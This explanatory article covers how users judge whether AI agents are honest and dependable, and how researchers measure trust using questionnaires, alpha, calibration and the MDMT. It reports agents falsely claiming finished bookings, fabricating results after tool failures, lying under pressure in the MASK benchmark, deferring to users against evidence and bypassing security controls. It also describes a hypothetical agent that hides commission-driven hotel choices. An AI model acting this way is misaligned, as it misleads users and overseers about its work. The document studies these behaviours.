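# How users judge the trustworthiness of AI agents: honesty, dependability and trust, and how they are measured

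## What users are asked to judge, and how judgements become numbers

An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also takes actions for a user, such as sending email or editing files. People who give work to an agent form opinions about whether it tells them the truth, whether it does what they rely on it to do, and how much they can let it do unsupervised. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) collect these opinions with questionnaires and compare them with users' behaviour and the systems' measured performance.

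Booking travel is an ordinary task for current AI agents. OpenAI says that its personal agents, called Dots, can make travel arrangements, as CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Suppose a user asks an agent to book two flights and three nights in a hotel, with a limit on the total price. A few minutes later, the agent reports that the booking is done. The user must decide whether to believe the report based on that one sentence.

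An agent's report that it has completed a task may be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service work in which an agent could tell a customer that a reservation had changed when the airline's database had no record of the change. In the airline tasks, 45% of the 393 failed runs ended with such a false claim, or roughly one run in ten overall. The models tested are now about a year old. A false report isn't necessarily dishonest, because honesty depends on what the speaker believes, but the customer reads the same message either way. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents invented results mostly when nothing in their input stated that a tool had failed; agents that were told of the failure reported it.

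*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent that completes a task once can fail when it runs the identical task again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores consistency separately from average success. It computes $(2p-1)^2$ for each task, where $p$ is the success rate over repeated runs, and averages the results. If one agent always books domestic trips correctly but always fails on foreign ones, and another succeeds half the time on both, then both succeed 50% of the time when half the trips are domestic. But the first agent's consistency score is 1 and the second's is 0. A user can learn to allow for the first agent's weakness, whereas one successful booking by the second is weak evidence about the next.

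The user could answer the immediate question by opening the airline's website, but checking takes time, and the user delegated the task to save time. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases one Reddit complaint that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the job by hand. In the paper's survey of 73 experienced users, the failures that participants rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice.

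### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much of the later research draws on, Lee and See argue that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where an "agent" is any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. Vulnerability is essential to this definition. A traveller who hands over a credit card for non-refundable fares and goes to bed needs to trust the agent, whereas one who watches every click and can cancel for free has little at stake and so little need to trust it.

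Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting the agent's advice, delegating the task or leaving the result unchecked. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using an older psychological framework, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the travel case, a user might believe that the agent got the last trip right, feel ready to count on it, plan to let it book again, and then leave the confirmation email unopened. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. Operators sometimes trust a machine but don't use it, because they have no time to switch it on or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which people have to rely on a system they do not trust highly.

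Researchers can observe reliance because it is behaviour, but trust is an attitude, so they have to ask people about it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022; XAI stands for explainable AI) therefore argues that questionnaires suit trust and observation suits reliance, and that each method is a poor substitute for the other.

In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness, the objective characteristics that would justify trust, from its perceived trustworthiness, which is how far people believe it has those characteristics. Either can be high while the other is low. The travel agent's actual trustworthiness depends partly on the share of trips it books correctly and on how closely its reports match the airline's records. Researchers can measure both of these without asking the user's opinion.

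Users cannot observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they have to infer it from cues (*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, 2023). In Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model, as summarised in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), the system provides cues that the user has to detect and then use. These cues vary in quality. A confirmation number is a good cue if the airline issued it but a misleading one if the agent made it up, and a confident tone may not indicate anything. Two people can therefore watch the same agent make the same booking and form different opinions of it, because they noticed different cues or gave them different weight.

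### From opinions to scores

A trust questionnaire consists of items, usually short statements, and a scale on which respondents rate how far they agree, such as from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Agreeing with some items signals distrust, so researchers reverse those answers before adding up the scores. On a seven-point scale, they subtract the answer from 8. The four items below come from a widely used scale that Everett and colleagues discuss, and our traveller's answers are invented.

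| Item | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I am confident in the system | 6 | 6 |
| The system is reliable | 6 | 6 |
| The system has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| The system is deceptive (reversed) | 3 | 5 |
| Average | | 5.25 |

Reversed items guard against respondents who agree with every statement. Someone who ticks 6 four times gets an average of 5 instead of 6, and their individual answers contradict each other.

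Using several items instead of one has a statistical purpose. Each answer contains some random error (a misread word, a passing mood), and the errors tend to cancel in an average, as *Scale validation in applied health research* explains. That works only if the items measure the same thing. Researchers therefore look at internal consistency, the degree to which answers to different items go together, and they usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. One way to picture alpha is to split the questionnaire into two halves in every possible way, estimate each time how well the halves agree, and average the estimates; *We Can Do Better*, a primer on building scales, counts ten such splits for six items. A standardised version, which *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* sets out, needs only the number of items $k$ and their average correlation $\bar r$ (a correlation of 1 means that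 two sets of answers move in perfect step, and 0 that they are unrelated):

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

By a common rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.7 is acceptable and 0.9 is excellent. Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.80. Twelve items with the same average correlation give 0.92, even though they are no more closely related. Designers can also raise alpha by repeatedly asking nearly the same question, which is why *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, treats values above 0.90 with suspicion.

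A high alpha also does not prove that the items measure one thing. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* calls internal consistency necessary for that but not sufficient. For example, a trust questionnaire might have six items about competence and six about honesty. If items correlate at 0.7 within each set but at only 0.1 between the sets, alpha for the whole questionnaire is 0.88, a respectable figure for a scale that mixes two nearly unrelated opinions. A user who gives the agent 7 for competence and 1 for honesty then gets the same average, 4, as a user who has no strong view on either.

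Factor analysis can detect this. It uses the correlations between items to find groups whose answers rise and fall together, called factors, and gives each item a loading, which in the simplest case is the correlation between that item and the factor. It would find two factors in the twelve items just described, and a careful researcher would report two scores. Real results are seldom this clear. In *Familiarity, attitude and practice of postgraduate health science students of Pakistan*, a survey about AI in research, 16 attitude items formed one factor with loadings from 0.40 to 0.68. Alpha was a high 0.87, but the factor accounted for only 34% of the variation in the answers.

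### Calibration and its two senses

Trust calibration is how well a user's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust in AI systems, measures calibration by subtracting the machine's estimated trustworthiness from the human's trust score. The user counts as well calibrated if the difference is within a margin. With a margin of 0.1, for example, a trust score of 0.9 for a system whose estimated trustworthiness is 0.7 is overtrust.

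The subtraction makes sense only if both numbers are in the same units, and questionnaire scores usually are not. Researchers can't tell whether an average trust score of 5.25 out of 7 is too high for an agent that gets 80% of bookings right. One solution is to ask users for a probability instead ("how likely is it that this answer is correct?"). Another is to change how well the system performs and see whether trust or reliance changes accordingly. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the second approach as the typical test. This approach also tests whether the system's trustworthiness *causes* users' trust, which the paper's definition of calibrated trust requires. A traveller who is 80% confident in an agent because of its friendly manner might match its 80% accuracy by luck, but would stay just as confident if the agent got worse.

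Even a well-founded average trust score doesn't show whether a user can tell which of an agent's actions are right. Suppose the agent books 100 trips and gets 80 right. Ana puts 80% confidence in every booking. Ben puts 60% on each of the 80 good bookings and 20% on each of the 20 bad ones, for an average of 52%. Ana's average matches the agent's accuracy, but her ratings don't distinguish good bookings from bad ones. Ben's ratings separate them perfectly, even though his average is 28 percentage points too low.

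Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure both abilities in people who judge an AI's answers. For the first, they group judgements by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. This average error is 0 for Ana and 0.36 for Ben. For the second, which they call discrimination, they pair right answers with wrong ones and count how often the person was more confident in the right one. Guessing would produce this result half the time. Ben would be more confident in the right answer every time, while Ana's identical ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

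The average level helps a user decide whether to use an agent, and discrimination helps them decide which results to check. To cut the undetected errors from 20 to 5, Ana has to check about 75 bookings chosen at random, while Ben has to check only 15. The word "calibration" sometimes covers both abilities and sometimes only the first, so a finding that users are "well calibrated" may not show whether they would catch a bad booking.

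Users' trust can be more detailed than one overall level without being a separate verdict on every output. Lee and See call this level of detail specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it differs between parts of a system, as when a traveller lets the agent search for hotels but never handle refunds. It has high temporal specificity when it follows changes in the system's capability from moment to moment.

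### Who is judging

Ben's talent depends on having evidence to judge from. The traveller can log in to the airline's site and look for the reservation. It is harder to check whether the fare was the best available or whether a stopover requires a visa, and users often consult an AI because they do not know the answer. A participant in *EUCA* (2021), a project on explaining AI to lay users, said of a medical system that even with its reasoning explained, "I cannot judge whether it's correct since it is a medical analysis". People who cannot check an answer themselves rely instead on things like the system's stated accuracy, the size of its dataset or the company's reputation.

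Steyvers and colleagues found that lay users could add little to an AI's accuracy. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions with an AI's help and chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those same questions. The models were weak by present standards, which if anything made their answers easier to improve on.

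Expertise and experience therefore affect what users can base a trust rating on. A programmer who reads the agent's code and a patient who reads its medical advice may both tick 6 for "The system is reliable", but the programmer can judge the work itself, while the patient must rely mostly on the agent's manner and reputation. Even experienced users report mainly what they can see on their screens. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, where 45% of participants worked in software engineering, 15 of the 17 people asked had seen an agent defer to them against the evidence, but only 5 of 17 had seen one bypass a security control. Mittal and colleagues suggest that this is because undue agreement is visible in an agent's replies, while an agent can bypass a control without the user seeing it. Bypassed controls may also be rarer.

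## How honesty, dependability and trust differ: philosophical and psychological accounts

A traveller might stop using an AI booking agent because it told them something false, or because it works one week and fails the next. In either case, the traveller would probably say "I don't trust it". Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether these are two complaints or one, and some philosophers hold that nobody can trust a machine.

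### Trust and mere reliance

Much of the philosophical debate goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. In one of Baier's examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours use his habits as a clock. If Kant slept in one morning, they might feel disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting only on his habits. People who trust someone count on that person's good will towards them. They give that person a chance to harm them, but do not expect him or her to take it.

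People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop and customers have nowhere else to go, they may keep buying there because they think the new security guards will frighten poisoners off. They are then relying on the would-be poisoners' fear. Baier adds that trust and reliance often mix. Customers may rely on the shopkeeper's interest in profits and also trust the shopkeeper to care whether they come to harm.

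Baier wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later philosophers ignored the second possibility and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. But "let down" fits software better. An agent that leaves the third night out of a hotel booking has hardly betrayed anyone, though the traveller may reasonably feel let down.

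Good will alone does not make someone trustworthy, either. In Baier's analysis, a person trusts someone *with* something and gives them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better exceeds that discretion and so acts untrustworthily, however kindly he meant it. An agent that moves a traveller to a more expensive hotel because guests rate it more highly also exceeds its discretion.

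Research on organisations arrived at a similar distinction. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Lee and See instead define trust as the attitude that leads to this willingness. Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves.

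These examples show that "dependable" is ambiguous. A dependable agent consistently does what the user expects, but "expect" can mean to predict something or to be entitled to it. Kant's neighbours could predict his habits but weren't entitled to them. Similarly, a traveller who has learned that an agent always fails to book foreign trips can predict those failures, but wouldn't call the agent dependable for such trips, because it was supposed to book them.

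### What trust rests on

In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill remarks that people asked "Do you trust schoolteachers?" might sensibly reply "To do what?" One might trust a particular teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. O'Neill says one has to ask whether someone is competent, honest and reliable to judge whether they are trustworthy in a given matter.

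Any of the three can be missing while the others are present. O'Neill has competent and honest friends whom she would not trust to post a letter, because they are forgetful. She doubts that she has many friends who are competent and reliable but extremely dishonest, and adds: "If so, I haven't yet spotted it." The joke has a serious side, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness if they are to succeed, as O'Neill argues in a lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*

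The lecture also distinguishes claims from commitments. After a car accident, for example, someone may have to judge whether one driver's account of the damage is true and whether another driver will keep a promise to pay for it. An AI agent makes both kinds of statement. Dependability matters most when it says "I'll book the trip", and honesty matters most when it later says "I have booked it".

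Mayer and colleagues also name three grounds for trust, but define them differently. *Ability* is skill in a particular area. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, aside from any profit motive. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts. They illustrate the differences with an employee looking for a mentor. A capable manager with high integrity but no attachment to the employee might use a mistake the employee confessed in whatever way best served the company. A kind but incapable manager might accidentally damage the employee's career.

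Lee and See adapted this scheme to machines. Their three grounds for trust are *performance* (what the system does and how well it has done it), *process* (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and *purpose* (why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended). They match process to integrity and purpose to benevolence. Everett and colleagues divide trust in AI more simply into performance trust, which concerns whether a system works reliably and well, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere.

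| Account | Where honesty falls | Where dependability falls |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | Under good will: we trust strangers not to misdirect us | Dependable habits alone support reliance, not trust |
| O'Neill | A ground of its own | A ground of its own, called reliability |
| Mayer and colleagues | Integrity (words match deeds), though a motive to lie suggests low benevolence | Integrity (consistent conduct, kept promises) |
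| Lee and See | Process (integrity, sincerity), though a motive to lie falls under purpose | Process, though "reliability" falls under performance |
| Everett and colleagues | Moral trust | Performance trust |

Honesty and dependability thus share a category in the two schemes with the longest history in trust research, while O'Neill keeps them apart, as do Everett and colleagues. Two closely related schemes also classify reliability differently. The management researcher Mishra had listed it as a ground for trust before Mayer and colleagues treated a lack of it as damage to integrity. Lee and See, who built on the work of Mayer and colleagues, classify it under performance. Two questionnaires could therefore contain the same item, "The system is reliable", and count it towards different scores.

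Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of integrity can mean inconsistency or bad principles, but they argue that the perceived level of integrity matters for trust, not the reasons behind it. This is reasonable for predicting whether an employee will take a risk on a manager. It is less helpful for deciding what to do about an AI agent, because an erratic agent and a lying one call for different precautions. In *Towards a unified measure of general interpersonal trust*, Hoang, Tanner and colleagues found separate factors for belief in others' honesty and belief in their reliability. Their questionnaires were about trust in people generally, so the finding does not settle how people think about AI.

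### Honesty and accuracy

A speaker is honest if they say what they take to be true and do not try to create false beliefs, and accurate if they are right. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty and accuracy separately in language models, the text-trained AI systems on which most current agents run. Its definitions compare a model's statement $S$, its belief $B$ and the truth $T$. A model is inaccurate if $B \neq T$. It lies if $S \neq B$ and it intends the listener to accept $S$.

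To apply these definitions, Ren and colleagues had to establish what a model believes. They asked each model about a fact three times in neutral terms, added two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and counted answers that agreed as the model's belief. They also raised the same fact in a situation where a falsehood would be useful, such as drafting a press statement, and checked whether the model contradicted its belief there. They built the intent to mislead into these situations and did not test for it separately.

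Suppose a traveller asks whether a fare is refundable. If the agent says "yes" because it read an outdated page, its answer is false but honest. If it knows the fare is not refundable and says "yes" to complete the sale, it lies. If the fare is refundable but the agent believes it is not, and it says "yes" to complete the sale, its answer is true but dishonest. A traveller who later checks the ticket would think worse of the honest agent than of the one that tried to deceive them but was accidentally right.

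Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and found that their rates of lying under pressure varied widely. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. These models are well over a year old and far behind today's, so the comparison across models is of more lasting interest than the individual rates. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. The rank correlations with computing power were 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, on a scale from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). Tests of factual knowledge therefore cannot stand in for tests of honesty.

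The MASK scores need careful reading too, because they describe models under pressure to lie, and some of the lies would deceive a third party, not the user. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that dodged every question would score 100%. And because a model's "belief" is whatever it answers consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, a falsehood it repeats everywhere counts as a mistaken belief rather than a lie. Two checks give the method some support. In a sample of 150 cases, verdicts based on human labels agreed with the automated ones 86% of the time. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its answers matched their verdicts 84% of the time.

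Agents can also mislead without saying anything false, and MASK does not measure this. "This is the cheapest flight I found" is true even if the agent searched only one airline. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this pragmatic distortion and distinguishes it from fabrication (stating falsehoods) and omission (leaving out what matters). All 50 tests it surveyed covered fabrication, but only nine covered omission and three touched on pragmatic distortion. A good honesty score may therefore mean only that an agent seldom states falsehoods.

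Shi and colleagues avoid the problem of machine belief by defining deception through its effects. They count a system as deceptive if its outputs systematically create or maintain false beliefs, whatever goes on inside it. In their example, a model says that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may make the same claim because it filled a gap with something plausible, because its training rewarded agreeing with the user, or because the user's false belief would serve a goal it was pursuing. Their definition can cover all three cases, whereas the MASK definition treats the first as an error, not a lie.

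The broader definition suits a regulator who wants to prevent harm, since users end up misled in every case. But it makes a careless agent harder to distinguish from a lying one, and users may want to know which they have. They can't learn this from one message, but they can learn more from a pattern of errors. If an agent's mistakes about prices always favour the seller, random carelessness is an unlikely explanation, although training can also push errors in one direction without any aim behind them.

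### Dependability and competence

An agent can be competent without being dependable, because being able to do something doesn't mean doing it reliably. O'Neill's forgetful friends know how to post a letter but may not remember to do it. Mayer and colleagues treat ability as specific to a domain, so an analyst may have every technical skill and still be the wrong person to telephone an important customer.

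Engineers use "dependability" more broadly, as an umbrella term for qualities such as availability, reliability, safety and ease of maintenance. These often include "integrity", meaning that nobody has improperly altered the system. An engineer and a layperson could therefore agree that a system "has integrity" but mean different things by it.

### One agent, four ways

Honesty and dependability can combine in four ways, and each calls for different behaviour from the user. Suppose a travel agent books 100 trips, each under a price limit, and reports on every one. A dependable agent gets 98 trips right, while an undependable one gets 80 right and its failures follow no pattern the traveller could learn.

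An agent that is honest and dependable reports its two failures and the traveller fixes them, so delegating makes sense. The traveller should still check the booking on the airline's website before an expensive or important trip, because an honest agent can be mistaken about whether it went through.

If the agent is honest but undependable, it reports 20 failures. The traveller has to rebook a fifth of the trips, which takes time, but faces few unpleasant surprises. Whether the agent is worth using depends on how long rebooking takes and how much notice the traveller has; it would be a poor choice for a flight that leaves tonight. However, the agent can report only the failures it notices, and agents sometimes miss them. If it misses five of the 20, the traveller faces five hidden failures even though the agent was honest. A sensible user would therefore check a sample of the reported successes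 before trusting the rest.

Dishonesty increases the amount of checking the traveller has to do. Suppose the undependable agent knows about its 20 failures but reports 100 successes. Its reports are useless, because it would send the same message whatever had happened. The traveller has to check all 100 bookings to find the 20 bad ones, which is five checks for each failure found. Anyone who knows this should stop using the agent for whatever they can't easily check or undo, and it may then save no work.

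The dishonest but dependable agent is the hardest to deal with. It gets 98 trips right and hides two failures, so the traveller has to make 50 checks for each failure found, and few people would keep that up. It may also lie about something other than failure. Suppose it always books a real room within the price limit, but chooses hotels that pay its maker a commission and says nothing cheaper was available. The traveller can look up any reservation and find it. The agent's record of doing tasks well then makes people more confident in what it says, although that record is not evidence of honesty.

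A traveller who suspects this can still rely on the agent without counting on its good will, much as Baier's customers relied on the guards. The traveller can arrange the task so that the result doesn't depend on the agent's word, for example by naming the hotel and comparing prices elsewhere. This doesn't work for questions the traveller has no means of checking, such as whether a stopover requires a visa, so it is sensible to ask someone else about those.

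### Whether people can trust machines at all

Some philosophers would object to applying the word "trust" to AI. As Everett and colleagues summarise the argument, genuine trust requires a trustee that can act from good will or respond to commitments, and AI has no such motives. On this view, people can rely on an AI system as they rely on a chair, but they cannot trust it, so talk of "trust in AI" is "conceptual nonsense".

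Trust, in Baier's sense, means counting on someone's good will, and people can count on good will that isn't there. Victims of confidence tricksters do trust them, but their trust is misplaced. A traveller might trust an AI agent in the same way. The argument would then show that trusting AI is always a mistake, which is serious, but not that it is impossible. Its defenders could answer that a program, unlike a trickster, has no will that people could misjudge as good.

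For psychologists, the truster's perception of the other party is enough for the concept of trust to apply. Mayer and colleagues' definition covers any party the truster perceives as acting with volition. People seem to perceive AI in roughly this way. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This finding is evidence about how people think and speak, but it doesn't establish whether their trust is justified.

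Trust in a machine may still differ from trust in a person. Lee and See describe an experiment from 2000 in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller. Some knew it was automatic, while others believed it was another human operator. Those who believed it was human delegated more when they thought that they themselves looked untrustworthy, but this made no difference to those who knew it was a machine. Trust between people partly depends on how each thinks the other sees them, and participants apparently did not expect a machine to have a view of them.

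One reply to the objection is that users who trust an agent are really trusting the people who made it. Lee and See concede that automation "lacks intentionality", but say it embodies the intentions of its designers. Trust in organisations is also a familiar idea, and philosophers write about trust in groups, governments and science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust. Like the customers of Baier's shopkeeper, users can rely on a company's interest in profits and also trust its staff to care whether customers come to harm.

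The reply works better for some qualities than for others. Developers influence how honest their models are. Ren and colleagues attribute differences in honesty between models mainly to design decisions and later training, because larger models were not more honest. But developers do not choose each of a model's behaviours, so a well-meaning company can still release an agent that reports bookings it never made. A user may also find one of a company's agents dependable and another erratic, so trust in the company is too general to guide how far to trust each agent. Lee and See found no consistent link in earlier research between people's general trust and their trust in specific parties.

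Another reply, from the philosophical chapter *Trustworthiness*, is that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, whatever one's motives for fulfilling them. This requires care in making commitments as well as diligence in keeping them. By this standard, an agent that declined trips it couldn't book would do better than one that accepted every request. The account doesn't require good will, but critics can still ask whether "I'll book it" commits the agent, its maker or nobody.

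The definitions of honesty from Ren and colleagues and Shi and colleagues similarly don't require a view about whether machines have minds. The first is based on comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers when nothing is at stake, and the second on the beliefs that a system's outputs produce. So even if the philosophical objection is right, a user's opinion that an agent is honest can be correct or mistaken, and researchers can test it. They can also test opinions about dependability by running the agent repeatedly. But if the agent has no will, they can't check ratings of its good will against anything in the agent, and can only look at how its maker behaves.

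## Whether people separate honesty from dependability: sorting studies and rating patterns

Honesty and dependability can be defined separately, but a questionnaire can measure them separately only if respondents treat them as different things. Psychologists have tested this in two ways. In some studies, people sort words about trust into groups, which shows how they understand the words. In others, people rate a particular robot or AI system on those words, which shows whether they use the distinction when they judge something. People tend to sort "honest" and "dependable" into different groups, but those who rate a machine highly on one usually rate it highly on the other.

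### Sorting words about trust

Much of the sorting evidence comes from the development of one questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT). Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, designed it to measure trust in people, robots, AI systems and animals. They expected to find two kinds of trust: trust that an agent can complete a task, and trust that it won't put you at risk. In their first study, participants placed 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled", "reliable" and "honest", on a scale between the two kinds. The ratings suggested four groups of words instead: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere.

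In a second study, participants sorted 32 trust words and five words unrelated to trust into five bins. Four bins were labelled with the names of the four groups, and the fifth was for everything else. For the best-fitting words, between 51% and 88% of participants chose the same bin, compared with about 20% expected from random sorting. The labels made agreement easier, though, because someone who saw a bin marked "Sincere" only had to recognise that "genuine" means something similar.

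The third study, part of Ullman's doctoral research, removed the labels. It asked 92 people to sort 41 terms, including new ones about kindness, into two to six groups. Although fewer groups would have meant less work, 74% of participants made four or more. They could then name their groups, and the most common names were "moral" (30 people), "competent" (29), "honest" (28), "dependable" (23) and "caring" (21). Malle and Ullman also counted how often each pair of terms landed in the same group. They analysed these counts with four statistical methods, all of which supported five dimensions.

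Version 2 of the MDMT has four items for each dimension. Ren and Belpaeme (2024), in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour*, list them:

| Broad factor | Dimension | Items | Commonest name in the sorting study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent | Dependable |
| Performance trust | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous | Competent |
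| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity | Moral |
| Moral trust | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid | Honest |
| Moral trust | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill | Caring |

The sorting study is good evidence that people can tell these ideas apart, but its design encouraged them to make distinctions. The researchers chose the terms, and participants had to make at least two groups, so nobody could answer that all the words meant the same thing. Fewer than a third of participants named a group "honest", and a quarter named one "dependable". Others used similar names, such as "candid" or "reliable", but these totals don't show how many people made both groups.

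Sorting also tests only what people think words mean. Almost anyone would put "tall" and "heavy" in different groups, yet tall people tend to be heavier. Similarly, people might know that honesty and dependability differ but still expect a machine that has one to have the other.

### From word groups to scores

Each MDMT item is a word or short phrase, and respondents rate how well it describes the agent from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very"). They can instead choose "Does Not Fit" if they think the item makes no sense for that agent, as some might think of "ethical" for a vacuum cleaner. In *MDMT*, the instruction sheet for version 1, Ullman and Malle (2019) tell researchers to treat such answers as missing and average the ratings for each dimension. Suppose a traveller rates a booking agent 6 for "sincere" and "candid" and ticks "Does Not Fit" for the other six moral items in version 1. The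 agent's moral trust score is then 6, based on only two answers.

Neither version includes the word "honest", even though it was the most common name for one of the five groups. Both measure honesty through words such as "sincere", "candid" and "transparent", which aren't quite synonyms for it. For example, an agent that shows every step of its search is transparent, but it could still give a false summary at the end. Researchers sometimes adapt the list. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an experiment on flattering chatbots, used ten items, including "truthful" and "dependable".

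Version 1 has 16 items, eight for performance trust (labeled "capacity trust" in the instructions) and eight for moral trust. Suppose a user tries three booking agents. The first gets bookings right but seems to hide things, so the user gives it 6 on every performance item and 2 on every moral item. The second is open about its failures but fails often, so the user gives it 2 on every performance item and 6 on every moral item. The third seems middling in every way.

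| Agent | Performance trust | Moral trust | Average of all 16 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable but evasive | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Candid but error-prone | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Middling | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three agents have the same overall average, yet the user should check the first agent's claims and the second agent's work. The instructions for version 1 call for separate scores and don't mention a total. In version 2, a total would also depend on how many items each factor has. Twelve of its 20 items are moral, so the same ratings would give the evasive agent an average of 3.6 and the candid one 4.4.

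### Five groups of words, two patterns of ratings

Malle and Ullman report that when people rate an actual agent, analyses of the ratings typically find only two factors, performance and moral trust, rather than five separate dimensions. They also report that the subscales (the scores for single dimensions) often correlate above 0.50. Two scores that correlate at 0.50 share a quarter of their variation. They can still differ considerably, but a researcher who knows how reliable someone thinks a robot is can partly predict how sincere they think it is.

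In reply, Malle and Ullman concede that people may be able to make more distinctions than they do when they judge a given agent. They also argue that scores can correlate and still measure different things. Factor analysis and related methods tend to merge dimensions that usually occur together. On this view, a better test is to give people new information about one quality and see which scores change.

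The argument is sound, because ratings can correlate for reasons that have little to do with how people understand honesty. Some respondents tend to give high ratings on any scale. Others may reason that a company able to build a competent agent would also take care to make it truthful. However, people might form one overall impression and base every answer on it, in which case the separate scores would add very little. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by changing one quality of the agent at a time.

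Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, tried this with 798 people recruited online, 759 of whom gave usable answers. Each participant read about a robot in one of four settings and rated it on the 16 items of version 1. They then read that its behaviour had changed and rated it again. In one setting, the robot was an airport security officer that chose suspicious travellers for full-body searches. Depending on the version, one of four things about it got better or worse:

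- **Reliability:** it had completed its task 7 times out of 10, and now managed 10 or only 4.
- **Capability:** it now worked by itself, or only after a supervisor prompted it.
- **Ethics:** it had followed most of the airport's procedures, and now followed all of them or disregarded them.
- **Sincerity:** it now gave the reason for its choices, or did not give the real reason.

The Reliable and Capable scores rose and fell together, as did the Ethical and Sincere scores. If the subscales measured four separate opinions, news about reliability should mainly have changed the Reliable score. An analysis of the score changes found the same two groups, with all eight performance items in one and all eight moral items in the other. Ullman and Malle note that scores in the two groups also changed in similar ways, and they describe the results as partial support for a multidimensional view of trust.

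The moral scores were also less sensitive to changes in the robot's behaviour. Whether the behaviour improved or worsened accounted for about 40% of the variation in how much the Reliable and Capable scores changed, but only 17% for Ethical and Sincere. People may be slower to revise moral opinions of robots, or the stories may have contained clearer evidence about performance than about morality.

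News about the robot's sincerity had almost no effect on the scores, accounting for at most 3% of their variation. The wording may be part of the reason. The first part of the story did not mention reasons, so a robot that "does not communicate the real reason" might be staying silent rather than lying. The study gives some evidence that people distinguish a robot that fails at its task from one that breaks the rules, but it hardly tests how they react to one that deceives them.

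A later doctoral dissertation, *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman, 2021), gave the subscales more support. It tested the questionnaire on both robots and people. According to Malle and Ullman, all five subscales in its final study responded differently to different kinds of information. For example, information about kindness changed the Benevolent score more than it changed the other scores. It also changed the Benevolent score more than information about reliability or sincerity did. Their paper gives no figures for these effects, and they say future research still has to show that the subscales respond separately in specific contexts.

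The *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* page in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human–robot interaction, rates version 2 as meeting only 23% of the database's guidelines for developing scales. The rating is low partly because Malle and Ullman's short paper leaves many details to the dissertation, so it reflects what the paper reports more than how well the questionnaire works. A more serious worry, raised in *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024), is that the measure was validated online and may not work reliably in real interactions. People may respond differently to finding that an agent has lied about their hotel than to reading that a robot hid its reasons.
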